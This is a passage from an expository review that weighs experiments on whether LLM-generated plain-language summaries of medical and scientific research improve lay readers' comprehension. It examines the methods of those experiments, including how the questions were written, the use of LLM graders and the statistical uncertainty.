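The study had 4,563 participants but only 31 texts. Its statistical analysis treats the participants, but not the texts, as a sample from a larger population. The significance tests therefore show that other people would probably also do better with these 31 simplified passages, but not that the gain would be as large with different passages.

This matters most for the biomedical result, which is based on five passages and ten questions. The three largest gains were 38, 28 and 28 points, nearly two thirds of the total for all ten questions, and the other seven averaged about seven points. With other articles, or other questions about the same articles, the average gain could have been well below or well above 14.6 points. A better analysis would let the effect of simplification vary from passage to passage, and would probably give a much wider margin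 of error.

Readers of the simplified text were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, and found the task easier, by 0.33. Both improvements were clear even though the gains in accuracy were small in many subjects, and the researchers warn against using confidence as a substitute for a comprehension test. Google launched the system as a feature called Simplify in its iPhone app on the day it announced the results. People select a passage on a web page and see an easier version without leaving the page, so they can readily check it against the original, unlike someone who reads a summary instead of the paper.

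### Summaries written for one reader

ReLay bears more directly on research summaries than the other two experiments, because people read whole summaries and the human-written ones came from Cochrane. The average gain of 0.8 points out of 12 is about seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to twelve. All nine quality ratings rose too. The largest increase was for how well the summary explained unfamiliar concepts, from 3.82 to 4.27 out of 5.

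Readers' ratings had almost no correlation with their comprehension scores (at most 0.08 in either direction). With only 50 readers, the study could have missed a true correlation of about 0.3, so this is limited evidence that the two are unrelated. Still, the higher ratings can't be used to support the higher scores.

The most serious problem with the experiment is that Chan and colleagues included the comprehension questions in the prompt GPT-5.2 used to write the personalised summaries. The prompt, printed in an appendix, required the summary to let a careful reader work out every correct answer and instructed the model to avoid statements that might support a wrong one.

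The Cochrane summaries also had an advantage, which partly offsets GPT-5.2's access to the questions. GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each abstract, under instructions that the Cochrane summary alone should be enough to answer them, and medical annotators chose four. Both texts were therefore supposed to contain all the answers. But GPT-5.2 could still focus on the four chosen questions and leave out anything distracting, whereas the Cochrane authors wrote for patients in general and didn't know which questions would come up.

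ReLay is therefore decent evidence that a model can explain a paper clearly when the prompt tells it what readers need to learn. It didn't test whether a model can choose what to include without that help, which is much of the difficulty in summarising. Chan and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment without the questions in the prompt. They could also add a group that reads an ordinary LLM summary, to separate the benefit of personalisation from that of a newer model.

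The fixed order is a smaller worry. Chan and colleagues put the Cochrane summaries first because talking to a chatbot might teach people ways of reading that would help them with the Cochrane texts. They checked for practice effects and found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries. Scores jumped when readers switched from one kind to the other, which is more consistent with a real effect than with gradual learning, though the chatbot conversation may account for some of the jump. The sample also shrank from 83 people who finished the first stage to 50 who completed the last, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested.

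#### When the conversation misleads

Of the thirteen readers who scored lower with the personalised summaries, eight lost just one point, which could easily be chance. The other five had averaged about 11 out of 12 on the Cochrane texts, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. But when Chan and colleagues read these five readers' conversations, they found some that had probably misled the reader.

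One reader asked about a review of childcare programmes to improve children's diet and exercise. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, which made them sound promising, but the review had found little or no effect. The reader then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another reader asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant. This reader presumably learned the terms, but missed several questions about whether the treatments worked and what harm they did.

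In the third example, a chatbot discussing two cough medicines emphasised that doctors recommend them for children over two. The test asked about safety concerns, which applied to children under two, and the reader picked the older group. The chatbot's statement wasn't exactly wrong, but it drew attention to the wrong age group. These cases also show how a reader's questions can make a summary worse. A reader who doesn't know what the important finding is may never ask about it, and a summary based on their questions may give it less space.

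#### More relevant, with less factual support

In a separate part of the project, Chan and colleagues measured how personalisation affects accuracy. They had five models write new summaries, some from the abstract alone and some with information about the intended reader. That information was either a list of the reader's survey answers or a short first-person life story based on the same facts.

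To score a summary, one LLM split it into single claims and sorted them into those that restated the abstract and those that added something. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each claim had full, partial or no support:

score = (fully supported claims + ½ × partly supported claims) / all claims

The LLM checked claims that restated the abstract against the abstract itself to measure the summary's faithfulness. It checked added claims against five excerpts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to measure what Chan and colleagues call factuality. On a sample of 77 claims, the LLM's verdict matched the majority of three medical annotators 91% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2's summaries, along with a score for how fully they answered the questions readers had asked.

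| What GPT-5.2 received | Readers' questions answered | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 0.425 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Abstract and survey answers | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Abstract and life story | 0.557 | 0.923 | 0.488 |

Personalised summaries covered more of what readers wanted to know, but a smaller proportion of their claims was supported. Faithfulness to the source fell only a little, while support for the added explanations fell more. Background of this kind may have helped readers of the human summaries in Guo and colleagues' experiment. If lay readers need it, a model that supplies it will often add information that isn't in the source.

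A correct definition of a placebo could score zero for factuality if none of the five excerpts happened to define one, so a score of 0.488 doesn't mean that half of the explanations were false. The comparison between the prompts is also not quite fair. The prompt for the unpersonalised summaries told the model to use only the content of the abstract, while the personalised prompts left out that rule and asked for explanations suited to the reader. The looser instructions, rather than personalisation, may account for some of the drop. Chan and colleagues scored newly written summaries, not the ones their fifty readers had seen, so the higher comprehension and the weaker factual support were measured on different texts.

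## The case that it depends on the reader and the topic

The experiments described so far mostly report an average effect across a group of readers and a set of texts. On a third view, that average is of little use to a publisher or a patient. The same summary may help a newcomer and do nothing for someone who knows the field, and a model may explain one study well and another badly. If so, experiments should be expected to disagree, because each uses different readers and different papers. Google's results varied greatly by subject, which fits this view.

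### Two topics at a hospital in Split

The clearest test with patients is the trial in Split, Croatia. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 133 people with breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs to read either Cochrane's original Croatian summaries (67 patients) or summaries by ChatGPT-4o (66 patients). Every patient read about both exercise during adjuvant therapy (treatment that supports the main one, often after surgery) and psychological support.

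The trial's registration, the University of Split's *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*, limits participation to women having chemotherapy or radiotherapy, who had more reason to care about the content than paid online readers do. ChatGPT generated its summaries from the reviews' scientific abstracts. The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to try what they had read about. Comprehension was a secondary outcome, tested with five questions on the treatment's benefits and risks and the quality of the evidence.

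The researchers found no significant overall difference in comprehension, intention, trust, clarity or confidence. But that could mean that the author of a summary never matters, or that ChatGPT helped on one topic and hurt on the other. To separate these possibilities, they used a statistical model that in simplified form is

score = m + b₁ × AI + b₂ × topic + b₃ × (AI × topic) + r + e

AI is 1 for patients who read ChatGPT's summaries and 0 for the rest, and topic can be 1 for psychological support and 0 for exercise. m, r and e work as in Guo and colleagues' regression. The effect of ChatGPT's summaries is b₁ for exercise and b₁ + b₃ for psychological support. The third view predicts that b₃, the interaction, isn't zero. Split found a significant interaction for comprehension, intention and confidence.

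An interaction can be significant even when neither topic shows a clear difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT's readers average 3.9 out of 5 on exercise and Cochrane's average 3.6, and that the scores are reversed on psychological support. In a trial of this size, a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. The swing of 0.6 between topics is harder to dismiss because every patient read about both, so researchers can compare each person's two scores. Within a topic, the significant difference that the researchers single out was in confidence, not comprehension. Patients were surer of their decision about psychological support after reading ChatGPT's version.

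The trial can't show whether the topic itself matters, because it used only one pair of summaries per topic, and the researchers would need several reviews on each. Perhaps one Cochrane summary was unusually good, or one of ChatGPT's left out something needed to answer a question. Still, the topic might matter. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, had already found that ChatGPT's versions of Cochrane's cancer summaries were less analytical and more emotional in tone, which might suit psychological support better than exercise.

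#### What the equivalence test adds

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two summaries work equally well, since a small trial can miss a real effect. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Someone must first choose a margin, Δ, for the largest difference that they would ignore. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the summaries count as equivalent when

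−Δ < d − t × SE  and  d + t × SE < Δ

where t is about 1.66 for a trial of this size. These are two one-sided tests, one against ChatGPT's version being worse by Δ or more and the other against its being better by that much. Comprehension, intention, trust and clarity passed. Confidence didn't.

This equivalence test is better evidence than a p-value above 0.05. If scores had a standard deviation of one question, a trial of this size that found no difference could rule out gaps larger than about 0.3 questions on a single topic, or six percentage points. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory and post hoc, meaning they planned it after the trial. A margin (Δ) chosen that late can be made wide enough for almost any result to pass. The test also compares averages across both topics. In the invented example those averages are equal, so the summaries would pass as equivalent even though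 the better choice depended on the topic.

### Newcomers and readers who know the topic

While the Split trial compared topics, *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared readers, in three online studies with about 200 people each. The studies used three summaries of each of ten papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum. The most complex summary used the paper's own sentences, lightly edited. A science writer wrote the two plainer versions for the first study, GPT-3 wrote them for the second, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them for the third. Each person read one summary at each level of complexity, each about a different paper, and rated how familiar the topic was.

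One of the researchers replaced any machine-written passage that contained a factual error. GPT-3 had made errors in 14 of 120 passages, and GPT-3.5 in none.

In all three studies, people who had never heard of the topic found the plainest version easier to read than the paper's own sentences. People who knew the most about the topic rated the versions about the same. The table shows the results for people who had never heard of the topic, and its last two columns give the plainest version's advantage on five-point scales.

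| Who wrote the plainest version | Average words | Details kept from the most complex version | Gain in ease | Gain in perceived understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 359 | 48% | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| GPT-3 | 259 | 42% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,005 | 98% | 0.36 | 0.42 |

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain every detail instead of dropping any. The model kept nearly everything, but its summaries were about twice as long as the text they simplified, and most of the newcomers' advantage disappeared. The study also used a different model and different participants, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that a plain summary feels easy largely because it leaves things out, and that a summary can't be short, complete and easy for a beginner at once.

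August and colleagues recorded which sections of each summary people opened, but didn't test comprehension. The five sections covered the paper's aim, methods, findings, limitations and real-world impact, and readers had to click on each one to read it. In the first study, the readers most familiar with a topic left an average of about 0.7 more sections closed in the plainest version than in the most complex one. In the second, the difference was 0.9. Leaving sections closed limits what readers can learn from a summary, even a clearly written one.

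August and colleagues conclude that plain summaries encourage knowledgeable readers to ignore information, often the limitations. The evidence for this is thin. In the first study, only 26 of 597 responses came from the most familiar group. In the second, 54 of 573 came from people who said they had written research papers on the topic, which is implausibly many for a random set of popular papers. The first study had no such responses and the third had five. The second study also no longer required participants to have a special qualification for reliable work, and more of them admitted cheating. Guo and colleagues' self-declared experts scored about as well as chance, which is another reason to distrust claims of expertise.

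The third study didn't repeat the pattern. Moderately familiar readers skipped more, and they skipped more of the middle version than of either the plainest or the most complex. Limitations made up 25% of all skipped sections, only somewhat more than the 20% expected if skips were spread evenly across sections.

### When clearer text helps less

The idea that plain text suits some readers and not others is much older than LLMs. Its best-known source is *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara and colleagues, 1996), which is about cohesion, or how explicitly a text connects its ideas. A writer makes a text more cohesive by defining terms, stating causes, adding background, and repeating a noun instead of using a vague "it".

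Psychologists distinguish between the textbase and the situation model that a reader builds from a text. The textbase is a network of the ideas the text states. The situation model combines these ideas with what the reader already knows to give an understanding of what the text describes. After reading about the imaginary trial of evening walks, a reader with a good textbase can repeat that the walkers fell asleep sooner but slept no longer in total. A reader with a good situation model can also work out that, if the walkers went to bed at their usual time, they must have woken earlier or spent more of the night awake.

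In the first of two experiments, McNamara and colleagues gave junior high school students one of three versions of a biology text, and those who read the better organised and more explanatory versions understood more. In the second, they used four versions that varied the links between sentences and the overall organisation separately. Students who knew little about the subject did better with cohesive text, while those who knew a lot did better with the least cohesive version.

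The researchers explain this by how much work the reader does. When a text leaves out a connection, a knowledgeable reader supplies it from memory and so ties the new facts to old ones. If the text states the connection, this reader can follow along without thinking much. A beginner doesn't know enough to fill the gap. Filling gaps should therefore help with questions that need inference or problem solving, which depend on the situation model, rather than with recall or questions about stated facts, and the 1996 results fit this pattern.

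Other experiments support parts of the explanation. In *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010) had people explain a text to themselves as they read. The quality of these explanations was more closely related to comprehension when the text had fewer links between sentences, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. *Learning from History Text* (Voss and Silfies, 1996) found that learning from a text that spelled out causes depended on reading skill, while learning from one that didn't depended on prior knowledge. People may therefore need reading skill, but not background knowledge, to learn from an explicit text.

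The evidence that cohesive text can hurt knowledgeable readers is less consistent. In *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) reviewed the work of McNamara's group and found three patterns on tests of the situation model. Sometimes cohesion made no difference. Sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with less cohesive text, while beginners did equally well with both. The two groups showed opposite effects only sometimes. Reading skill also matters. In a later experiment with 143 college students, knowledgeable readers gained from less cohesive text only if they had weaker comprehension skills, while the skilled ones did better with the cohesive version.

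McNamara also worked on a larger study that found no such effect. McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, first tested what 511 high school students knew about ecosystems and the history of women's suffrage, then gave them a reading test on one of these subjects, with either more cohesive or less cohesive texts. On ecosystems, students averaged 46.1% with the more cohesive texts and 45.3% with the less cohesive ones. On suffrage, they averaged 33.9% and 34.4%, respectively. Prior knowledge strongly predicted the scores, but it didn't significantly change the effect of cohesion in either subject (p = 0.87 and 0.33).

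This result is some evidence against the theory, but it doesn't settle whether the theory holds for summaries. McCarthy and colleagues changed the texts by adding or removing connecting words and repeated vocabulary, without checking whether the changes affected the material the questions covered. A good plain language summary also adds explanations. In a study of fourth-graders, McNamara concluded that connecting words alone probably wouldn't help young readers enough with difficult texts. This is consistent with the suspicion that GPT-4's summaries in Guo and colleagues' experiment lacked background.

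Based on these experiments, explanation probably helps beginners most, and publishers have little reason to make summaries harder for experts' sake. Experts may gain nothing from a plain summary, but they are more likely to lose time or skip a section than to understand less.

### Looking for reader effects in LLM summaries

If the reader matters as much as the third view implies, large trials of LLM summaries should show it. In the best candidate so far, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), 453 adults read three summaries each. One group read Cochrane's published summaries, and the other read versions that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT and then checked, correcting some wrong numbers. Average comprehension was 88.9% with the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% with Cochrane's, and the 95%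 confidence interval for the difference was only about −2 to 2 percentage points.

Devane and colleagues also looked for groups of readers who responded differently. They report an interaction with age (p = 0.023), but it is based on a subgroup of 14 people, and checking several subgroups can occasionally produce a result like this by chance. ReLay, with fifty readers, found no reader characteristic that reliably predicted who benefited.

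These null results are evidence against large differences between readers, at least among people like those in the trials. Devane and colleagues admitted only people who scored at least 7 out of 10 for English reading proficiency, which excluded many of the readers who might need a plain summary most. Participants also answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly, so most had little room to do better with one version than the other, and a harder test might have revealed differences between readers.

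Sample size is a further problem. Suppose a trial splits its readers into two equal halves, those who know the topic and those who don't, and compares the effect of LLM summaries in each. Each half has only half the readers, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times that of the whole trial. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, which makes it twice as large:

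SE(difference between halves) = √2 × √2 × SE(overall) = 2 × SE(overall)

A trial therefore needs about four times as many readers to detect a difference in effect between two halves of its readers as to detect an overall effect of the same size. The margin of error for that difference would be about four percentage points instead of two for Devane and colleagues, and about ten instead of five for ReLay. LLM summaries could therefore help beginners several points more than experts without ReLay detecting the difference.

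A trial designed for this question would give people a short knowledge test before they read, as McCarthy and colleagues did, because self-rated familiarity is unreliable.

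## Whether the comprehension tests are comparable

Differences between readers can't be the whole reason the experiments disagree. Guo and colleagues and Markowitz both had GPT-4 summarise abstracts, and both recruited American adults online. Yet Guo's readers understood less from GPT-4's summaries than from human ones, while Markowitz's readers understood more. The two experiments used different human texts and different tests.

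### Compared with what

For an LLM writing for lay readers, a significance statement is easier to improve on than a Cochrane summary. Google's experiment used an even easier comparison. The full paper on it, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), compared Gemini's rewrites with the difficult passages themselves.

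| Study | Comparison text | Model | Readers | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Human summaries, mostly by the papers' authors | GPT-4 | 150 US adults without medical training | Three multiple-choice questions; recall | More correct answers with human summaries; no clear difference in recall |
| Markowitz | Significance statements from PNAS | GPT-4 | 250 US adults | One multiple-choice question; written summary from memory | No significant difference on the question; more accurate written summaries with GPT-4 |
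| Guidroz and colleagues | Original passages | Gemini 1.5 | 4,563 adults without expertise in the subject | Two multiple-choice questions per passage | 48.2% with Gemini, 44.3% with the originals |
| Chan and colleagues | Cochrane summaries | GPT-5.2, after a chat with the reader | 50 US adults without medical training | Four tick-all-that-apply questions per summary | 9.83 out of 12 with GPT-5.2, 9.03 with Cochrane |
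| University of Split | Cochrane summaries in Croatian | ChatGPT-4o | 133 patients with breast cancer | Five questions per summary | No significant difference overall, but the effect varied by topic |
| Devane and colleagues | Cochrane summaries | ChatGPT, with human checking | 453 US adults without health training | Ten multiple-choice questions per summary | 88.9% with AI assistance, 89.0% with Cochrane |

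Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compare LLM summaries with different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers answer 45% of questions correctly after reading an abstract, 55% after an LLM summary and 65% after a good human summary. An experimenter who compares the LLM summary with the abstract will correctly report a gain of ten percentage points, and one who compares it with the human summary will correctly report a loss of ten.

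Guo and colleagues had no group that read only the abstract, which is the realistic alternative for most papers, so their study can't show whether a summary that does worse than a good human one is still better than no summary. The nearest evidence is Google's gain of 14.6 points for biomedical articles (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6), but that test used short passages, and a summary of a whole paper might help more or less.

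None of the six experiments had a group that answered the questions without reading anything. Such a group would show how much people can get right from general knowledge and guesswork. The lack of one matters most for Devane and colleagues, whose readers got nearly nine in ten questions right. According to their protocol, two of every ten questions were about the health problem and why the review was important, and a sensible person might often work out the answers to these from the options given.

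### Where the questions come from

The choice of text used to write a test's questions can alone favour one summary over another. Imagine a paper with ten key points. Summary A covers points 1 to 6, and summary B covers points 4 to 9. The two are equally clear, and readers of either one correctly answer 85% of questions on points it covers and 25% on points it omits, which is the rate expected from guessing among four options.

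If the experimenter writes one question on each point in A, A's readers score 85%. B covers only three of those six points, so its readers average 85% on half the questions and 25% on the other half, or 55%. If the questions come from B instead, B's readers score 85% and A's score 55%. If they come from the whole paper, each summary covers six points out of ten, and both groups score 61%. In general, for a summary that covers a share c of the tested points,

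expected score = 25% + 60% × c

A ten-point gap could therefore arise if the texts differed in coverage by only one-sixth of the questions. Guo and colleagues' experiment used three questions per text, so GPT-4's summaries would only have to omit one answer for every two abstracts. It isn't clear which text Llama 3 used to write those questions, so a difference in coverage could explain the result even if the texts were equally clear.

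The source of the questions can also hide a real difference between summaries. Suppose B is clearer than A, so B's readers correctly answer 90% of questions on the points their summary covers, while A's readers answer only 80%. B's readers would still score lower on questions written from A (57.5% versus 80%), but higher on questions written from the whole paper (64% versus 58%).

Markowitz avoided the problem by having Gemini write only questions that readers could answer from either text. In the example, that leaves points 4 to 6, on which both groups score 85%. This is a fair way to compare wording, but it can't show whether a summary has dropped something important, because the test excludes anything missing from either text.

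Devane and colleagues based their questions on the headings of Cochrane's template. Each set had two questions on the topic, two on the review's aims and methods, three on the main results, two on the limits and strength of the evidence, and one on how recent the evidence was. The draft prompt for the LLM required the same template, so both summaries probably contained nearly all the answers, which makes a tie much less surprising. The trial is good evidence that an LLM can explain a study about as well as Cochrane's writers when a template determines the content and people check the result. That is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding if the main problem with GPT-4's summaries in their experiment was missing content.

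Even when questions cover the whole paper, someone has to decide which points are key. Both summaries in the example omit point 10, and both would still score 61% if that point were a serious side effect. In ReLay, three medical annotators chose four of ten questions for each abstract. On the ten abstracts they all labelled, their choices before discussion overlapped by 41% (the number of questions chosen in common, divided by the number that anyone chose). Two people picking four questions each at random would overlap by about 27%. The annotators agreed more than that, but other careful people could easily have produced a different test.

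### What a right answer shows

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished the textbase from the situation model. His theory also has a more basic level, the surface form, which is memory for the exact wording. The imaginary trial of evening walks shows how questions can be aimed at each level. Readers have seen summary B, in which the walkers "fell asleep twelve minutes sooner but slept no longer in total".

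- **Surface form:** Was the phrase in the summary "slept no longer in total" or "got no extra sleep overall"?
- **Textbase:** Did the walkers sleep longer in total than the people who read a leaflet?
- **Situation model:** A man falls asleep at once but wakes at four every morning. Does this trial give him good reason to expect more sleep if he takes evening walks?

The answer to the last question is no, but it isn't in the summary. A reader has to understand that the benefit was in getting to sleep, which isn't this man's problem.

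Most of the tests target the textbase. Guo and colleagues' questions about a study's motivation, methods and results mostly concern stated content, as do Devane and colleagues' questions. Markowitz's question about the overall meaning requires the reader to combine several statements, but not necessarily to go beyond them. When the correct option repeats a phrase from the summary, a reader can find it by matching words, so the question tests little more than the surface form. Guo and colleagues' recall score, which counts shared words, has the same weakness.

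ReLay came closest to testing the situation model. GPT-4o wrote its questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank questions from remembering a fact up to applying or judging it. The annotators labelled each question as low or high in cognitive demand. But the main result combines the two kinds, so a gain of 0.8 points could come mostly from facts, mostly from inference, or from both.

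The levels matter for the dispute because different features of a summary should affect different levels. Replacing "fibrosis" with "scarring" helps a reader follow what the text states. Explaining why the study was done, or how a disease works, should help more with inference. If LLM summaries use simpler words but include less background, they could do well on a textbase test and badly on questions about a new situation, and none of the six experiments can rule this out.

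### With the text in view, and a week later

A wrong answer on an open-book test means the reader couldn't find or interpret the information. On a closed-book test, the reader may also have forgotten it. Google's simplified text had about the same advantage on both. In Markowitz's experiment, GPT-4 had a clear advantage only when readers could no longer see the text, but the answer format changed at the same time, so the difference may have had nothing to do with memory.

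Open-book tests work less well for long texts. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that readers of long texts might be searching for the answers instead of trying to understand, so the researchers switched to shorter passages. Whole summaries are much longer than those passages. ReLay's Cochrane summaries, for example, were on average more than four times as long as Google's passage on lung disease. An open-book test of a whole summary may therefore partly measure how easily people can find things in it, and clear headings could help with that as much as clear explanations.

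The better test depends on how people will use the summary. An open-book test suits a leaflet that a patient can keep and reread, while a closed-book test with a delay suits a summary that a patient reads on a phone and discusses with a doctor the following week.

No experiment in the table reports such a delay. Devane and colleagues planned a single session of 45 to 60 minutes. In ReLay, a median of three days separated the batches of summaries, but readers answered each summary's questions right after reading it. According to Kintsch's theory, exact wording fades fastest and the situation model lasts longest. Readers of a summary with more explanation could therefore score the same as readers of a simpler one on an immediate test, but higher a week later. The reverse could happen if the explanation made the summary so long that readers lost its main point.

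### LLMs as examiners

LLMs wrote the questions for Guo and colleagues, Markowitz, and ReLay. Google's researchers occasionally used Gemini for question ideas. People checked the questions in most cases, and a bad question usually hurts both groups of readers equally. Grading is riskier, because a biased grader can favour one group.

Two OpenAI models graded the written answers in Markowitz's experiment. They may share the same biases, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades were right. Readers of GPT-4's texts also wrote in a more detailed and concrete style, as measured by counts of adjectives and other kinds of words. Markowitz treats this as a further benefit of simple writing, which it may be, but it may also have raised the accuracy grades if the models tended to give detailed answers higher grades whether or not the details were correct.

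Written answers also depend on how much effort readers make. Guidroz and colleagues tried them in their pilots and gave up because many were too short to show what the reader had understood. They suspected that people who take surveys for pay want to finish quickly. Some of Markowitz's readers were presumably in a hurry as well, and a simple text gives a hurried reader more to write down. That advantage is real, but it comes partly from saving the reader effort, and a patient with a strong reason to understand might not need it.

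### Easy tests and hard tests

A gap of four percentage points means different things on different tests. Google's readers got fewer than half the questions right, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the gains tended to be larger on questions that few readers of the original could answer. In ReLay, ten of the fifty readers had perfect scores with the personalised summaries, so the test couldn't measure any further benefit for them. Devane and colleagues' readers were even closer to the maximum. They found the test easy even though the trial excluded anyone with education or work experience in health, according to its entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025).

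Log-odds allow a rough comparison between easy and hard tests:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Google's improvement from 44.3% to 48.2% correct raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.16. The same increase would raise the 89.0% score of Devane and colleagues' Cochrane group to about 90.5%, a gain of only one and a half points. Their confidence interval ran from about −2 to 2 points, so an effect as large as Google's could have gone undetected, and the two results don't contradict each other.

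Devane and colleagues had decided in advance to call the AI-assisted summaries non-inferior if they were no more than ten points worse. That margin is wider than the average gain in Google's experiment or in ReLay, so passing it means little. The narrow confidence interval is more informative. (The protocol also applies the margin to the wrong end of the interval. It subtracts the human score from the AI score, so an inferior AI summary would give a negative number, but the rule checks only the upper limit. The result passes at either end.)

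### Papers are a sample too

Google's experiment is not the only one with many readers and few texts. The uncertainty in any such experiment has two sources:

SE² = τ² / k + E²

SE is the standard error of the average benefit, k is the number of papers, and τ is how much the true benefit varies from paper to paper. E is the error from having a limited number of readers. Recruiting more readers reduces E but does not change τ²/k.

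Devane and colleagues used three Cochrane reviews, which they planned to choose for variety. Suppose the benefit of an LLM summary has a standard deviation of ten points across reviews. With only three reviews, that variation alone gives a standard error of 5.8 points and a margin of error of more than eleven. Their interval of about two points either way is therefore best read as applying to those three reviews. The standard error would be 1.8 points with Google's 31 texts and 1.4 with Guo and colleagues' 50 abstracts. The ten-point figure is invented, but Google's large differences between subject areas suggest that it isn't too high.

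Google's analysis doesn't account for differences between texts. Markowitz's statistical model is better because it allows some papers to be harder than others, but it assumes that GPT-4 helps equally with all of them. Devane and colleagues planned to treat both readers and summaries as samples, but three reviews are too few to estimate how much reviews differ. ReLay drew on 119 reviews, which is a good range for estimating an average. But it had only one to three readers for each review in each condition, too few to show which reviews GPT-5.2 explained badly.

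### What a newer model would change

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old, and even GPT-5.2, the newest model named in the table, is older than the models of late 2026. Research on similar medical texts uses models that are just as old. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues), which appeared in February 2026, studied GPT-4. The Italian study *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes the GPT-4 it used as a "legacy model".

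Recruiting readers takes up little of a trial's time. According to ISRCTN, Devane and colleagues submitted their trial for registration in November 2024 and enrolled all 465 participants in the first half of September 2025. The results appeared that December.

Guo and colleagues and Markowitz both used GPT-4, so the age of the models can't explain why their results disagree. It could help explain why GPT-5.2 did better against Cochrane's writers than GPT-4 did against a weaker set of human texts. Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o directly, without testing the summaries on readers. When the models received an abstract and a reader's survey answers, GPT-5.2's summaries covered 56% of what readers had asked about and GPT-4o's covered 40%. GPT-5.2 was no better at adding background that the researchers could verify. Its factuality score was 0.509 and GPT-4o's was 0.515, even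 though GPT-5.2 was the judge. GPT-5.2's summaries were also further from the reading level of the websites each reader normally used, differing by 3.6 school grades compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o.

A newer model would probably avoid some of the weaknesses in the older summaries. Devane and colleagues had to correct wrong numbers, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Devane and colleagues also planned to shorten any review too long for the model to take in at once, but a model with more capacity wouldn't need this. A model that follows instructions more closely than GPT-4 did for Guo and colleagues might add the background lay readers need, if the prompt asked for it.

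Other explanations would still apply with a better model. A model that receives only the abstract can't report a caveat that appears only in the body of the paper. If the questions come from the human summary, that summary keeps its advantage. A better model also wouldn't fix an easy test, a sample of only three reviews, or the lack of a comparison with readers who saw the abstract alone.

When an old experiment is repeated with a recent model, the model may have been trained on the human summaries, since many of them have been online for years. Devane and colleagues guarded against this by planning to use only reviews published after their model's training had ended. Without that precaution, a newer model might do well on Guo and colleagues' fifty abstracts partly because its training data included the human summaries used for comparison.

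## Whether readers can tell how well they have understood

Good comprehension questions are slow to write, and people can disagree about what they should cover. Asking readers what they think of a summary is much easier, and LLMs do well in studies that ask only that. Such studies would be good evidence of comprehension if people could tell how well they had understood a text. Psychologists began testing that ability decades before LLMs existed, and they have mostly found that people are not very good at it.

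### Four studies that asked for opinions

Ágústsdóttir and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o summarise the abstracts of 18 Cochrane reviews and compared the results with Cochrane's published summaries. Thirteen assessors, who didn't know which texts came from ChatGPT, scored them from 1 to 10 for how informative and readable they were and whether the level of detail was right. ChatGPT's median scores were 9, 10 and 9, while the human-written summaries got 8 on all three. Assessors thought ChatGPT's summary was good enough to submit with the review 64% of the time, compared with 36% for the human-written one.

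No assessor had to answer questions about what a review had found, so a high information score from one of the eleven lay assessors means that the person felt informed. The other two assessors belonged to a Cochrane editorial group and co-wrote the study. Each assessed all 36 texts, so they supplied half of the ratings.

These two assessors also used a checklist of content and style. This is better evidence because it covers what the texts contain. They were satisfied with the description of the evidence's limitations in 23 of 36 assessments of ChatGPT's summaries, compared with 13 of 36 for the human-written ones. But the checklist and ChatGPT's prompt were both based on Cochrane's guidance, which the human writers may not have followed. A summary can also describe a limitation well without its readers understanding it.

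In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers trained in other sciences compared summaries of computer science papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini. In 73 of 92 judgements, they chose the simplified version as the one that made the paper's main objective easier to understand. They were told to consider "Easier words, clear phrases, no ambiguity", which directed them to the wording, and they never had to say what the objective was.

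Small changes may have been enough to persuade them. In the 47 summaries the researchers measured, the LLM kept nearly all of the original wording (an average BLEU score of 0.95 out of 1). In one summary, it replaced "arbitrary threshold" with "chosen limit", which is easier to read but leaves out the fact that the threshold has no particular justification.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning about three versions of a paper's abstract. One was the original. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote another from the full paper and produced the third by editing the original. Readers chose the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others a little over a quarter of the time.

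The preference for the edited version depended on knowing who had written each abstract. The researchers told half of the readers, and this group picked the edited version 55% of the time. The other readers showed no significant preference, and they guessed the authorship correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as they would by chance. Readers also rated their agreement with 18 statements, including that the abstract lets readers grasp the essence of the research, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to say what that essence was.

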